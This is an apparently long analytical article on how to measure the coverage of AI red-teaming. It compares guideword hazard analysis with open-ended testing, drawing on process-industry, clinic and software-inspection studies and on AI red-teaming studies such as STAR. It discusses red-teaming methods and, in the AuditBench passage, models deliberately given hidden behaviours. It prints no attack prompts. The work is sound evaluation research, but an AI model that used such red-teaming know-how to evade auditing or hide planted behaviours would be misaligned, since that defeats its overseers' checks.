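Safety analysts in the chemical industry had a similar problem. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, observes that people often called hazard analyses incomplete, but with little scientific evidence either way. The paper proposes judging them by reliability, validity and coverage. Suokas had already tried this on HAZOP and one other method in a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, which gives each word a practical meaning:

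- Reliability is how far separate analysts agree when they study the same system independently.
- Coverage is how much a method finds of what it is meant to find, taking the results of other methods as the reference.
- Validity is how well the findings match the causes of real accidents.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Two guideword teams might agree almost perfectly because neither considered the assistant's memory, so the method would be reliable but leave a large gap. A method might also find everything other methods find, yet miss the failures that later cost the shop money, because the other methods miss them too.

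Low reliability can even be useful. If three teams using one method each find the same 25 failures, the company learns of 25. If three teams using another method each find 20 failures and none overlap, it learns of 60. The company should prefer the first method only if it can afford just one team.

### Share of planned cells examined

The simplest measure is the number of cells the team examined divided by the number it planned to examine:

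coverage = cells examined / cells planned

The retailer's refund node has 23 cells left after the team drops the useless ones. If the team gets through 20 of them before time runs out, its coverage is 20/23, or 87%. *STAR* (2024) applies a similar idea to red-teaming. It divides a risk area by parameters, such as the rule to break and the demographic group to target, and generates instructions from combinations of their values to get "comprehensive and even coverage".

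This measure is useful for spotting parts of the system that nobody has looked at, but it tracks effort rather than discovery. A team can tick a cell without noticing the hazard in it, as the ICI operators might have done with their tank's vent. A team can also raise its score by planning less, since dropping the three cells it never reached would raise its 87% to 100%.

The share of planned cells tested is also a poor way to compare guidewords with open-ended red-teaming, because open-ended testers have no planned cells. Sorting their transcripts into the guideword team's grid afterwards would score them on a plan they never had. Software testers use a similar measure, the share of a program's code that a test runs. Klees and colleagues found it in 14 of the 32 fuzzing papers they reviewed, but warn that it may correlate only weakly with the number of bugs found.

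### Evenness of spread over topics

Another approach is to sort the failures a team found into topics and ask how evenly they are spread. The usual formula is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of the team's failures that fall under a topic, and the sum runs over all the topics. Suppose two teams each find 40 failures in the refund node, and the topics are its four columns (amount, recipient, authorisation and timing). Team A finds ten in each column, so every *p* is 1/4 and H is 2 bits, the maximum for four topics. Team B finds 34 in the amount column and two in each of the others, so its H is 0.85 bits.

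*ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, divides the entropy by its maximum so that areas with different numbers of categories can be compared. Team A then scores 1 and Team B 0.42. The maximum must be calculated from the full list of topics, including those where a team found nothing. Otherwise a team with 20 failures in each of two topics and none in the others would get a score of 1 instead of 0.5.

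Entropy doesn't measure how many failures a team found. A team with only four failures, one in each column, scores the same as Team A, which found 40. An even spread may also be the wrong target. If most of an assistant's faults are in refund amounts, a team that found every fault would score badly.

The result also depends on who chooses the topics. If the guideword facilitator does, the topics will probably match what the guideword team was told to look for. The topics should describe the failures, not the wording of the attacks. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks can look varied by the usual numerical measures of sentence meaning but still share a style and expose the same kind of risk.

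### Share of known failures found

If someone already knows about some of the failures, the calculation is easy:

coverage = known failures found / known failures

Engineers can create known failures by planting faults. The retailer's engineers could take a copy of the assistant and delete the instruction to get the customer's agreement, or make the order search return yesterday's records. If they plant 20 such faults and a team finds 13, the team scores 65%. This is the closest thing to checking the team's findings against a list of correct answers, and Klees and colleagues recommend judging fuzzers by the known bugs they find.

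Planted faults can also give a rough idea of how many real ones remain. Suppose the same team finds 26 failures that nobody planted. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those 26 are 65% of the total, so there are 40 in all and 14 are still undiscovered. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace this idea to a 1972 report by Mills. They also cite the main objection, that planted software faults tend to be much easier to find than natural ones.

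The choice of planted faults can change which auditing method performs better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent with various tools could identify hidden behaviours in 56 language models, each of which had been given one of 14 such behaviours. The agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat access, but in only 37 when it also had reports from an automated auditing program called Petri. It found a tendency to defer to users in 17 runs with chat alone and 41 with the reports. An experimenter who had planted only one of these behaviours would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about whether Petri's reports help.

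The training method also mattered. The agent's best tool worked very well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. For the retailer, a fault such as "the assistant pays twice" closely matches a guideword, so whoever plants the faults should not know which methods the teams will use.

The other way to get known failures is to wait for real incidents, as Suokas did with accident records. These faults are natural, but rare ones may take years to appear. This method is also biased against successful teams. If a team finds a failure and the retailer fixes it, that failure never causes an incident, so the later record consists mostly of what the team missed. A fairer test would use an old version of the assistant whose incidents the retailer has already recorded, and teams that don't know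 about those incidents.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Capture-recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch another batch and see how many have marks. To count failures, one team's findings serve as the marked animals and another team's as the second catch. Chapman's version of the formula is:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

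N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures each team found, and m is the number both found. Suppose Team A finds 30 failures and Team B, working separately, finds 40, with 12 in common. Team B has found 12 of Team A's 30, or 40%. If it finds all failures at that rate, its 40 are 40% of a total of 100. Chapman's formula corrects for small samples and gives 31 × 41 / 13 − 1, or about 97. The teams have found 58 different failures between them, so about 39 are left, and their combined coverage is about 60%.

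This only works if the teams are independent and all failures are about equally easy to find. Suppose the assistant has 204 failures, 24 easy to find and 180 hard. Team A finds 15 easy and 15 hard ones, while Team B finds 16 easy and 24 hard ones. By chance, they should share 10 of the easy ones (15 × 16 / 24) and 2 of the hard ones (15 × 24 / 180). The teams have again found 30 and 40 failures with 12 in common, so the formula still gives 97, less than half the true number. Most of the overlap comes from the easy failures, so Team B looks far better at finding hard ones than it is.

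Briand and colleagues tested several such formulas on inspections of software documents whose defects they already knew. The estimates were usually too low, and the problem was worst with fewer than four inspectors, so the researchers advise against using the method with so few. With four or more, the best formulas assumed that some defects are harder to find than others, and their estimates were typically off by 5% to 16%.

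Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to estimate unreported cases of disease. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because dependence between sources cannot be detected with only two. Another formula, Chao's lower bound, is less affected by dependence, according to *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis*. For two teams, the formula is (n₁ + n₂)² / 4m, which gives 102 in this example, so it hardly helps here.

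The estimate can also be too high. A guideword team and an open-ended team may look in such different places that they rarely find the same failure, and a small overlap raises the estimate. Two teams using the same method will probably share blind spots, so their estimate is best treated as a minimum.

Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure that nobody has seen, rather than estimating the total. The developer can stop testing when this limit is low enough. On recorded sessions with coding agents, the limit fell below 10% after about 3,000 sessions on average. The method requires sessions that represent real use, or that differ from it in a known way, so it suits a retailer's customer logs better than sessions in which a team deliberately looks for failures. The result also depends on what counts as a new kind of failure.

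### Variety, severity and success rate

These measures differ from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a failure. Suppose one tester discovers that the assistant forgets earlier refunds in a new chat, tries to exploit this 100 times, and succeeds 90 times. Another tries 100 different ideas, and 15 of them work, each exposing a different failure. The first tester has the higher success rate but has found only one failure, while the second has found 15.

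These two goals can conflict. *RedTopic* (2025) reports that in existing automated methods, the variety of topics falls as the success rate rises. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate. The success rate also depends on what the testers were told to do. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) consider the rate uninterpretable without those instructions.

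The number of failures also doesn't show how severe they are. The fifteen failures might all be slightly wrong delivery dates, while the single failure loses the shop money every day. A points system that counts one serious failure as ten minor ones would produce a single score, but the score would hide that debatable weighting. It is clearer to report how many different failures each team found at each level of severity.

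Very rare disasters are a problem for any measure based on sampling. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### A fair comparison

A fair trial of guidewords against open-ended red-teaming would give every team an assistant with the same model, instructions, software and customer records, and with its memory cleared between teams. Otherwise, the effect of an update halfway through could be mistaken for a difference between the methods. Every team should also get the same written design intent, so that failures teams could find with good documents alone aren't attributed to the guidewords.

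The teams also need equal person-hours, including preparation and the time of the facilitator and recorder. A guideword team of six that spends one day in a meeting and another testing has used as much time as twelve people testing for a day. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared a guideword method with a more detailed one at a clinic. They gave both groups the same diagram of the clinic's work and matched the participants by occupation, but one session lasted two hours and the other six, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results was due to time.

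Recording when each failure was found would help. In one fuzzing experiment by Klees and colleagues, one fuzzer had found no crashes after 13 hours while its rival had found nearly 40, but by 24 hours the counts were 39 and 52. Guideword teams spend their first hours working on paper, so a short trial would put them at a disadvantage.

Each method needs several teams, with people assigned at random. Klees and colleagues found one run in which the older fuzzer produced about 1,200 crashes to the newer one's 800, but over 30 runs of each, the older fuzzer's median was 400 and the newer one's was about 1,250. Thirty human teams per method would be very expensive, but two or three are too few. With three per method, there is a one in ten chance that every team using one method would beat every team using the other, even if the methods were equally good. With five per method, the chance is less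 than one in a hundred.

An entry in a guideword table is only a suspicion, so a finding from either method should count only after someone reproduces it on the live assistant, with the same number of attempts for everyone. Someone should then rewrite the findings in a common format, without guidewords or other clues to their origin, so that people who do not know which method produced them can decide which are duplicates. A sensible rule is to treat two findings as the same failure if one specific repair would stop both, though a single change to the assistant's instructions might stop several different failures.

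Two people should do the matching independently, because they may disagree about what counts as a match. When two of the researchers in the clinic study first compared their lists of matches, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even small disagreements can change the estimate a lot. In the capture-recapture example, three more matches would lower the estimated total from 97 to 78, and three fewer would raise it to 126.

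Once the duplicates are merged, a separate panel should rate the severity of each failure without knowing which method or how many teams found it.

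## How much do guideword studies find in the industries that use them?

Engineers have used HAZOP for about sixty years, but few researchers have tested how many hazards it finds. Most of the evidence comes from accident records and from comparing what different methods or teams found. In related experiments, software engineers have tested whether people find more faults in a document when they have a list to guide them.

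### Comparing HAZOP with accident records

In his 1985 dissertation, Suokas measured the reliability, coverage and validity of HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis. He judged how much any gaps mattered by looking at the number of remedies each method suggested and the numbers of accidents and days off work.

Both methods produced a lot of useful information but missed some things that contribute to accidents. Suokas attributes the omissions partly to how the methods search, which he says resembles "a heuristic rather than an algorithmic procedure". Unlike an algorithm, which gives the same answer whoever runs it, a HAZOP gives results that depend on the team.

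Three years later, *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) estimated the size of the gap. Suokas and Pyy collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They worked out what had contributed to each event, then judged whether four methods, applied to the whole plant, would have identified those factors. The methods were HAZOP, action error analysis (which covers operators' mistakes), failure mode and effect analysis (which covers the ways each component can fail) and the management oversight and risk tree (which covers weaknesses in management).

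Suokas and Pyy judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the contributors overall, including 66% of those involving physical equipment, 49% of those involving human actions, and 33% of those involving management and information. The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, operators' misreadings of what the plant was doing, and design errors. When Suokas and Pyy expected an analysis to cover a management problem, they mostly expected it to do so in general terms. For example, a team might have noted that training was poor without foreseeing the mistake that followed.

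The 55% covers all four methods, not HAZOP alone. It is also a judgement about analyses that nobody carried out. People who already know how an accident happened tend to think it was easy to foresee, so the true figure may be lower. But these incidents had all got past the plants' existing precautions, so they may have been harder to foresee than most.

*Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) uses a much larger sample, a database of 1,000 major incidents from 1940 to 2005. Duguid, a consultant, built it over 15 years of analysing such incidents. He recorded an absent or unsatisfactory HAZOP in 38% of them. The share fell from 60% before 1970 to 40% in the 1970s and 27% after 1999. He estimated that an adequate HAZOP would have picked up 70% of the design errors.

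These figures are weaker evidence than they look. HAZOP barely existed before 1970, so if Duguid had counted every incident at a plant that hadn't done one, the earliest figure would be close to 100%. He presumably counted only incidents he thought a good HAZOP could have prevented, which assumes the method works. The database also leaves out plants that had no incidents. Finding a missing or poor HAZOP in 27% of incidents would be strong evidence for the method if only 5% of plants had that problem, but no evidence if 27% did.

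In the database, the share of incidents with an absent or unsatisfactory HAZOP has fallen since the 1970s from 40% to 15% in the petroleum industry. In the chemical industry it has fallen only from 45% to 43%, even though a chemical company invented the method. Duguid concludes that HAZOP can be very effective and that chemical companies need to catch up.

Another possible explanation is that chemical plants have hazards that are harder to find by discussion. Runaway reactions, which heat themselves until they can't be controlled, rose from 32% of the chemical industry's major incidents to 47% after 1990. Duguid lists the failure to test properly for possible runaway reactions as a common problem. A HAZOP team can ask about "more temperature", but it can't answer the question if nobody has tested the reaction.

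Even a completed study can miss hazards. US regulators have required hazard analyses for certain very dangerous processes since the early 1990s. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) describes analyses that missed or underestimated hazards, based on accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. These cases don't show how often this happens, because the Board investigates accidents and not the plants where the analysis worked.

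*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) uses a newer check that doesn't depend on accidents. For 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia, it compares the safeguards in each team's worksheets with those on the plant's drawings. The completeness of the lists varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and tended to improve when teams repeated the study. These differences are worrying because listing an alarm that is already on the drawing should be much easier than imagining a new hazard.

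### Repeating a HAZOP

Companies repeat HAZOPs every few years, and the repeat studies give some idea of how many risks remained after the earlier ones. In *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, Kenny (2019) reports on ExxonMobil's refineries, including the one at Fawley in England, where he works. Each new HAZOP of the same unit found substantially fewer medium and high risks than the one before. Kenny takes this as a sign that the early studies found the main risks and the company dealt with them.

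The same pattern would appear if teams that went through the same drawings in the same way ran out of things to notice. ExxonMobil's experience with "Delta HAZOPs" suggests this is part of the explanation. In these reviews, the team looks at what has changed since the last study, including records of alarms, near misses and equipment failures. The first two at Fawley produced about half as many comments as an ordinary HAZOP would have, but identified more significant risks.

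One team examined an alarm that warns operators when a tower is close to overfilling. An earlier assessment had rated the risk as low. Records showed the alarm had gone off 14 times since then, often because the unit kept shutting down unexpectedly and restarting. The site had also cut its tests of the alarm from several a year to one every three or four years. On a visit to the tower, the team found that the alarm's sensor sat within the normal range of liquid levels, so operators might have got used to ignoring it. The team raised the risk rating to medium for this tower and the others of its type, eight in all.

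The previous HAZOP had already identified the overfilling hazard, but its risk estimate had gone out of date. No guideword would have revealed that, because the evidence was in the operating data. The company is describing its own programme, and its evidence from Fawley comes from only two reviews, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Two groups at one clinic

The clinic study by Potts and colleagues came closest to a trial comparing two methods. It took place at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and adjust their doses according to regular blood tests. Each of the two groups had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used hazard analysis before. The same facilitators led both sessions, one after the other on the same day, so that the groups couldn't confer.

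One group used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), which is brainstorming guided by guidewords and prompts. At each step of the clinic's work, the facilitators asked what would happen if, for example, nobody obtained the list of patients. The other group used a healthcare version of failure mode and effect analysis, asking how and why each step could fail, then rating how likely and serious each failure was. Neither method is HAZOP, though SWIFT is fairly closely related to it.

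| | What-if group | Failure-mode group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of session | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

Each group missed more than half of what the other found, including some important risks. The failure-mode group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the what-if group's list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of recording the wrong dose. Two of the what-if group's three main concerns were on the failure-mode group's list, but not among its high risks.

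Potts and colleagues estimate that the service had about 190 risks, using Chapman's formula and counting each partial match as half a match. Together the two groups found about 110 distinct risks, so they would have missed about 80. The estimate drops to about 150 if all partial matches count as full matches and rises to about 260 if none count. The true number may be higher still, because the groups shared a diagram and facilitators and so probably missed some of the same risks.

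Some of those blind spots are known. Earlier investigations had found that communication with family doctors and other services was a key problem, but both lists largely left it out because the diagram covered only the work the clinic controlled. The failure-mode group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis. The final list included only a narrower item about patients understanding a new dose. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, even though the clinic takes blood.

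The small overlap could be due to the methods, the people or the extra four hours. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test by Shebl and colleagues that helps a little to separate these explanations. Two groups applied failure mode and effect analysis to the same hospital process. Only a few risks appeared on both lists, and the groups disagreed about how severe those were. If two groups using the same method differ this widely, much of the difference at the clinic was probably due to who took part.

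Nearly all the participants at the clinic thought their session had identified the most serious hazards, and nine of the ten also wanted more time. The lists suggest that at least some participants were wrong about the hazards, so a team's satisfaction with its own session is poor evidence of coverage.

Better evidence is rare in healthcare. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* (Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of ways to identify risks around surgery. Only five reported on the quality of the method, and all five concerned direct observation or questionnaires. None of the studies of failure-mode or what-if analysis did.

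The review also gives a reason to be careful about judging a hazard analysis against accident records. An analysis could match a hospital's records perfectly and still miss most of what goes wrong there, because staff may report only a small share of it. In one study of 211 operations, observers in the room reported 65 departures from normal practice per 100 operations, while staff reported seven per 100 on handwritten cards and one per 100 in the electronic system.

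### Experiments on software inspection

Software engineers can run more controlled tests, because they can give many people the same document and count the known faults each person finds. Porter, Votta and Basili did this with 48 students in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1995). Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* and compared them with the students.

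Teams of three inspected written requirements for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. The first document had 42 known faults and the second had 26, none of them planted by the researchers. Each person read the document alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to combine its findings. Ad hoc reviewers had only a description of the types of fault. Checklist reviewers also had a list of questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In scenario teams, each reviewer followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions.

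Professional teams using scenarios found 38% of the faults, compared with 21% for the other professional teams. For students, the figures were 51% and 35%. The checklist helped neither professionals nor students. Professionals with a checklist found 17% of the faults in the water-level document, while those without one found 24%. In the cruise control document, the figures were 15% and 27%.

The scenarios did well even though they addressed only about half the faults that the checklist covered. This suggests that people find more when each looks hard for a few things than when everyone looks for everything. HAZOP only partly works this way. It has a procedure, but the whole team considers every guideword together, and members divide the work only in that each knows a different subject.

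The advantage of scenarios is also in doubt. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) repeated the experiment with the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios did better. Porter's account on a University of Maryland page lists this replication among those "consistent with our original findings", which seems to contradict the replication's abstract. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004), 43 students received either scenarios or focused checklists, which differed only in whether they told the reader how to proceed. The extra guidance made no difference to what the students found, and they preferred the checklists.

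Results for ordinary checklists are more consistent. Lanubile and Visaggio also found no difference between checklist and ad hoc teams. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), ad hoc reviewers found 43% of the defects and checklist reviewers 35%, not a significant difference.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran a larger experiment that separates the effect of a list from the effect of knowing what to look for. They asked 150 developers to review code with two planted security flaws. One wrote personal data into a log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm.

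| Instructions | Developers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a short checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own count is 28 out of 41.)

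Braz and colleagues report that developers who were thinking about security had eight times the odds of finding a flaw. Developers who weren't told to look for security flaws found 12% of them, while the three groups who were told found 54% overall. The instruction produced almost all of this gain. Neither checklist added anything significant, even though the tailored one had only seven items, all relevant to the code.

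Many of those who missed the MD5 flaw did not know that MD5 was unsafe. One developer with a checklist had considered the algorithm and decided it was a good choice. ICI's operators likewise did not recognize the danger with their tank's vent.

How much a checklist helps may depend on the task. The magazine Horizons describes an experiment in which Wurzel Gonçalves gave 70 people a plain checklist for reviewing code, a step-by-step guided one or nothing. The guided checklist helped inexperienced reviewers with simple code, but the plain one worked better on complex code. Gonçalves thinks the guided one interfered with people's own approach. The participants found few defects with any of these aids, so this is weak evidence.

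These results may not apply fully to guidewords, which do not list known faults as a checklist does. The experiments count only faults that the researchers already knew about, so they don't measure how well a method helps people find unexpected ones. Still, the results make it less safe to assume that a list must help.

The experiments also cast some doubt on meetings, which are central to HAZOP. In the professional teams that Porter and Votta studied, meetings turned up new faults amounting to 5% of the total on average, but the teams also failed to report 6.7% that someone had already found alone. Lanubile and Visaggio likewise found that meetings did not improve detection. A HAZOP meeting has a better chance of improving it, because its members have different expertise and have not already searched the design alone. Still, having each member write down some suspicions before the discussion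 would take little time.

### What carries over to AI models

Teams would probably disagree over the retailer's table too, because people would fill it in much as they fill in a plant's. One team would probably miss a lot that a second team, working separately, would find. The clinic's trouble with its diagram is also likely to recur. A diagram that stops at the assistant's own software would leave out the courier who reports a return and the staff who receive a handover.

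The percentages should not carry over to language models. Suokas and Pyy expected hazard analysis to do best on physical equipment, and a language model has no mechanical parts. An assistant that misunderstands a customer or misreads an order is more like an operator who misjudges the state of a plant, and such misjudgments were among the hardest contributors to identify. Runaway reactions may be the closest comparison because, like a language model's failures, they are hard to predict from a drawing, though a language model is much cheaper to test.

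Of these experiments, the one by Braz and colleagues gives the most reason to doubt guidewords. A checklist did not further help developers who had already been told to look for security flaws, and open-ended red-teamers are in a similar position because they already know they are looking for failures. But the developers had only one small piece of code to read. A list might help more with a system of six nodes, where testers could spend a week on refunds and forget to test the assistant's memory. None of these experiments measured whether a list prevents such omissions.

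ExxonMobil's use of operating data should transfer well to deployed AI models. The retailer can record every conversation and refund, so a team revisiting the table could start with the cases where customers complained or staff had to step in.

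## Do structured instructions widen what AI red-teamers find?

Nobody seems to have published a trial that compares a guideword study with open-ended red-teaming on the same model. The nearest evidence comes from studies that gave red-teamers other kinds of structure, such as a template, a list of topics or a more exact description of the harm to look for. Some used human attackers and others used AI. Several measured how often attacks worked, not how many different failures they exposed.

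### What testers do with loose instructions

Structured instructions can widen a search only if it would otherwise leave gaps. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six real exercises, and found such gaps in the exercises. The six covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Organisers often gave testers a broad goal and hoped that different people would try different things, but some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there.

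Short sessions may have limited the variety of findings more than open-ended instructions did. Crowdworkers and contest visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, so risks that take longer to probe could go untested. Feffer and colleagues note that none of the six exercises gave a crowd of testers both open-ended instructions and plenty of time, and they think this combination could produce more variety. Giving testers more time might therefore widen what they find as much as giving them a list to follow.

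The review also contains evidence for loose methods. In all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic evaluations seemed to have missed. But those evaluations were mostly automatic toxicity scores, human ratings and sets of test questions, and none resembled a HAZOP.

According to the review, specific instructions can push testers towards problems the organisers already had in mind, while vague ones can produce findings with little relevance to real use. Guidewords are supposed to avoid this trade-off, because applying "more" to a refund gives testers a place to look without suggesting what they will find.

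### Steering 225 testers

The closest study with human testers is *STAR*, from Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company's language model and tried to make it break its safety rules. Before each conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five parameters:

- the rule to break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- a use to imitate, such as looking up information or seeking entertainment
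- a topic, which the tester chose but had to settle on before starting
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

One set of instructions, for example, directed the tester to get the chatbot to help people obtain dangerous goods, using any means of persuasion and pretending to be learning about a subject. The template fixed the target but left the tactics open. A test from a guideword table would do much the same, since "refunds on one order add up to more than 100 dollars" specifies the failure but not how to cause it.

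The researchers claim "improved coverage of the risk surface" in their abstract. To support this, they compared their conversations with those from an exercise that Anthropic published in 2022 and from the DEF CON contest of August 2023, in which visitors tested eight models. Both exercises had given looser instructions. The researchers also included real conversations that users of a commercial system had flagged because the model behaved badly. They sampled up to about 4,000 conversations from each source, used software to sort all of them into 20 clusters by meaning, and labelled the clusters by hand.

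*STAR* describes this result inconsistently. It reports in the main text that the *STAR* conversations show less clustering than the others, but in the caption to the same map it describes coverage and clustering as "similar". In the discussion, it claims only that "open-ended instructions do not provide broader coverage" than structured ones, which is considerably weaker than the claim in the abstract.

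We calculated the entropy figures below from the paper's published counts of conversations in each cluster. The paper itself does not include these figures. With 20 clusters, the maximum entropy is 4.32 bits.

| Source of conversations | Entropy (bits) | Number of equally common topics with the same entropy | Share in the three largest clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *STAR* | 3.30 | 10 | 56% |
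| Anthropic | 3.42 | 11 | 52% |
| Flagged by users | 3.51 | 11 | 55% |
| DEF CON | 3.67 | 13 | 43% |

By this measure, the structured instructions produced the least even spread of the four. The three largest *STAR* clusters concerned bias against women, racism and medical topics, which were the areas the instructions had directed people to test. Only seven of the 3,976 conversations fell in the cluster on personal and financial data, one in the cluster on maths, and none in the cluster on software and image analysis.

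The template therefore steered testers towards chosen areas rather than spreading them more evenly over all topics. This is still useful, because attacks within those areas were spread fairly evenly over the groups, except for a few for which the researchers could not recruit enough participants. An organiser who wanted an even spread over all 20 topics could presumably have written a template for that. Coverage depends on how evenly the plan divides the system, so a HAZOP team that defined five nodes for refunds and one for everything else would also get uneven coverage.

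The table doesn't show that loose instructions work better, either. The exercises used different models, testers, dates and goals, and the researchers acknowledge that they compared existing datasets rather than running a controlled experiment. The clusters may partly reflect each model's writing style. They also group attempts, successful or not, so a cluster of 500 conversations might contain no model failures.

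The last source in the comparison, conversations flagged by users, shows gaps in both approaches. About 30% of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, compared with only 88 (less than 1%) of the 11,626 conversations from the three red-teaming exercises. Another 13% of the flagged conversations were in the cluster on software and image analysis, which included only 12 red-teaming conversations. Part of the gap exists because the *STAR* testers could not upload files and because users may flag answers that are merely useless, though a retailer would want to know about those too.

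A guideword study plausibly has an advantage here because it starts from what the product does rather than from a list of harms. When the retailer's team reached the reply node, it would have to consider ordinary advice to customers. But nobody has shown that this happens in practice.

### Finding failures in combinations

The strongest result for structure in *STAR* is a combined effect of race and gender (p = 0.004 for hate speech and p = 0.016 for stereotypes). The model was more likely to produce harmful content about some groups of non-white women, though the researchers found no significant difference by race or gender alone. They could compare the target groups because the program had assigned them at random.

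Testers who chose their own targets might have found an example of this, but they probably would not have produced enough comparable conversations to show a pattern. For the retailer, the equivalent might be an assistant that handles partial refunds and Spanish correctly when they come up separately, but makes mistakes with partial refunds in Spanish.

Such findings need many tests, because the number of conversations needed for a reliable result on every pair of values grows with the product of the number of values. Running each of the 23 refund deviations 20 times in three languages would take the retailer 1,380 runs for the refund node alone. Automated testing makes that practical, but human testers could not do it in a week.

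The researchers stopped at five parameters because people can follow only so many instructions at once. They warn that such constraints may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest that specialists treat the instructions as inspiration or a starting point. A good HAZOP facilitator uses guidewords similarly.

### Deciding whether the model failed

Judging the conversations took 1,622 of the 3,236 paid hours, slightly more than holding them. Two annotators read each conversation, rated it on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings in writing. The researchers matched annotators to the subject. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, fact-checkers judged those on public affairs, and members of a targeted group judged attacks on that group. The researchers also collected some ratings from people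 outside the group to measure the effect of matching.

Matched annotators judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. For unmatched annotators, the paper gives 30% in its text but 39% in its table. The table is more believable because it also gives 41% for each of the two rules separately, although a combined rate of 39% cannot be right if both parts are 41%. The gap was therefore probably four to six percentage points, not fifteen. The combined gap was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but when the rules were taken separately, only hate speech showed a significant difference, at 50% against 41%.

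Matched annotators also objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while unmatched annotators more often excused a response because it included a disclaimer.

Matching testers to the targeted group made no clear difference. Testers from that group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, and other testers did so in 29%.

When two annotators' ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a separate rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Most of these arbitrators weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. Their comments show that many disagreements came from unclear rules. For example, annotators could not agree on whether a story that depicts stereotypes also promotes them, or whether a model is to blame when an attacker tricks it into a harmful answer late in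 a conversation. Overall agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Comparing methods by how many different failures they find requires agreement on what counts as a failure. A guideword team's written design intent should settle some disagreements about this in advance.

### Changing only the instructions

A later study comes closer to a controlled experiment, but it used AI attackers. In their 2026 paper on framing, Feffer and colleagues first collected 228 examples of red-teaming, 38 by people and 190 automated, and compared the instructions. These ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from "make the AI behave badly" to lists of harms with criteria for each. Even when two exercises nominally tested the same system for the same harm, their instructions to testers could be almost entirely different.

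The experiment used five sets of instructions written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of specificity, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the low level named only physical harm, the medium level named loss of life, and the high level added one way of causing it. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five models with openly available weights. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a usable response, and another model judged whether they had succeeded.

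| Harm | Low specificity | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

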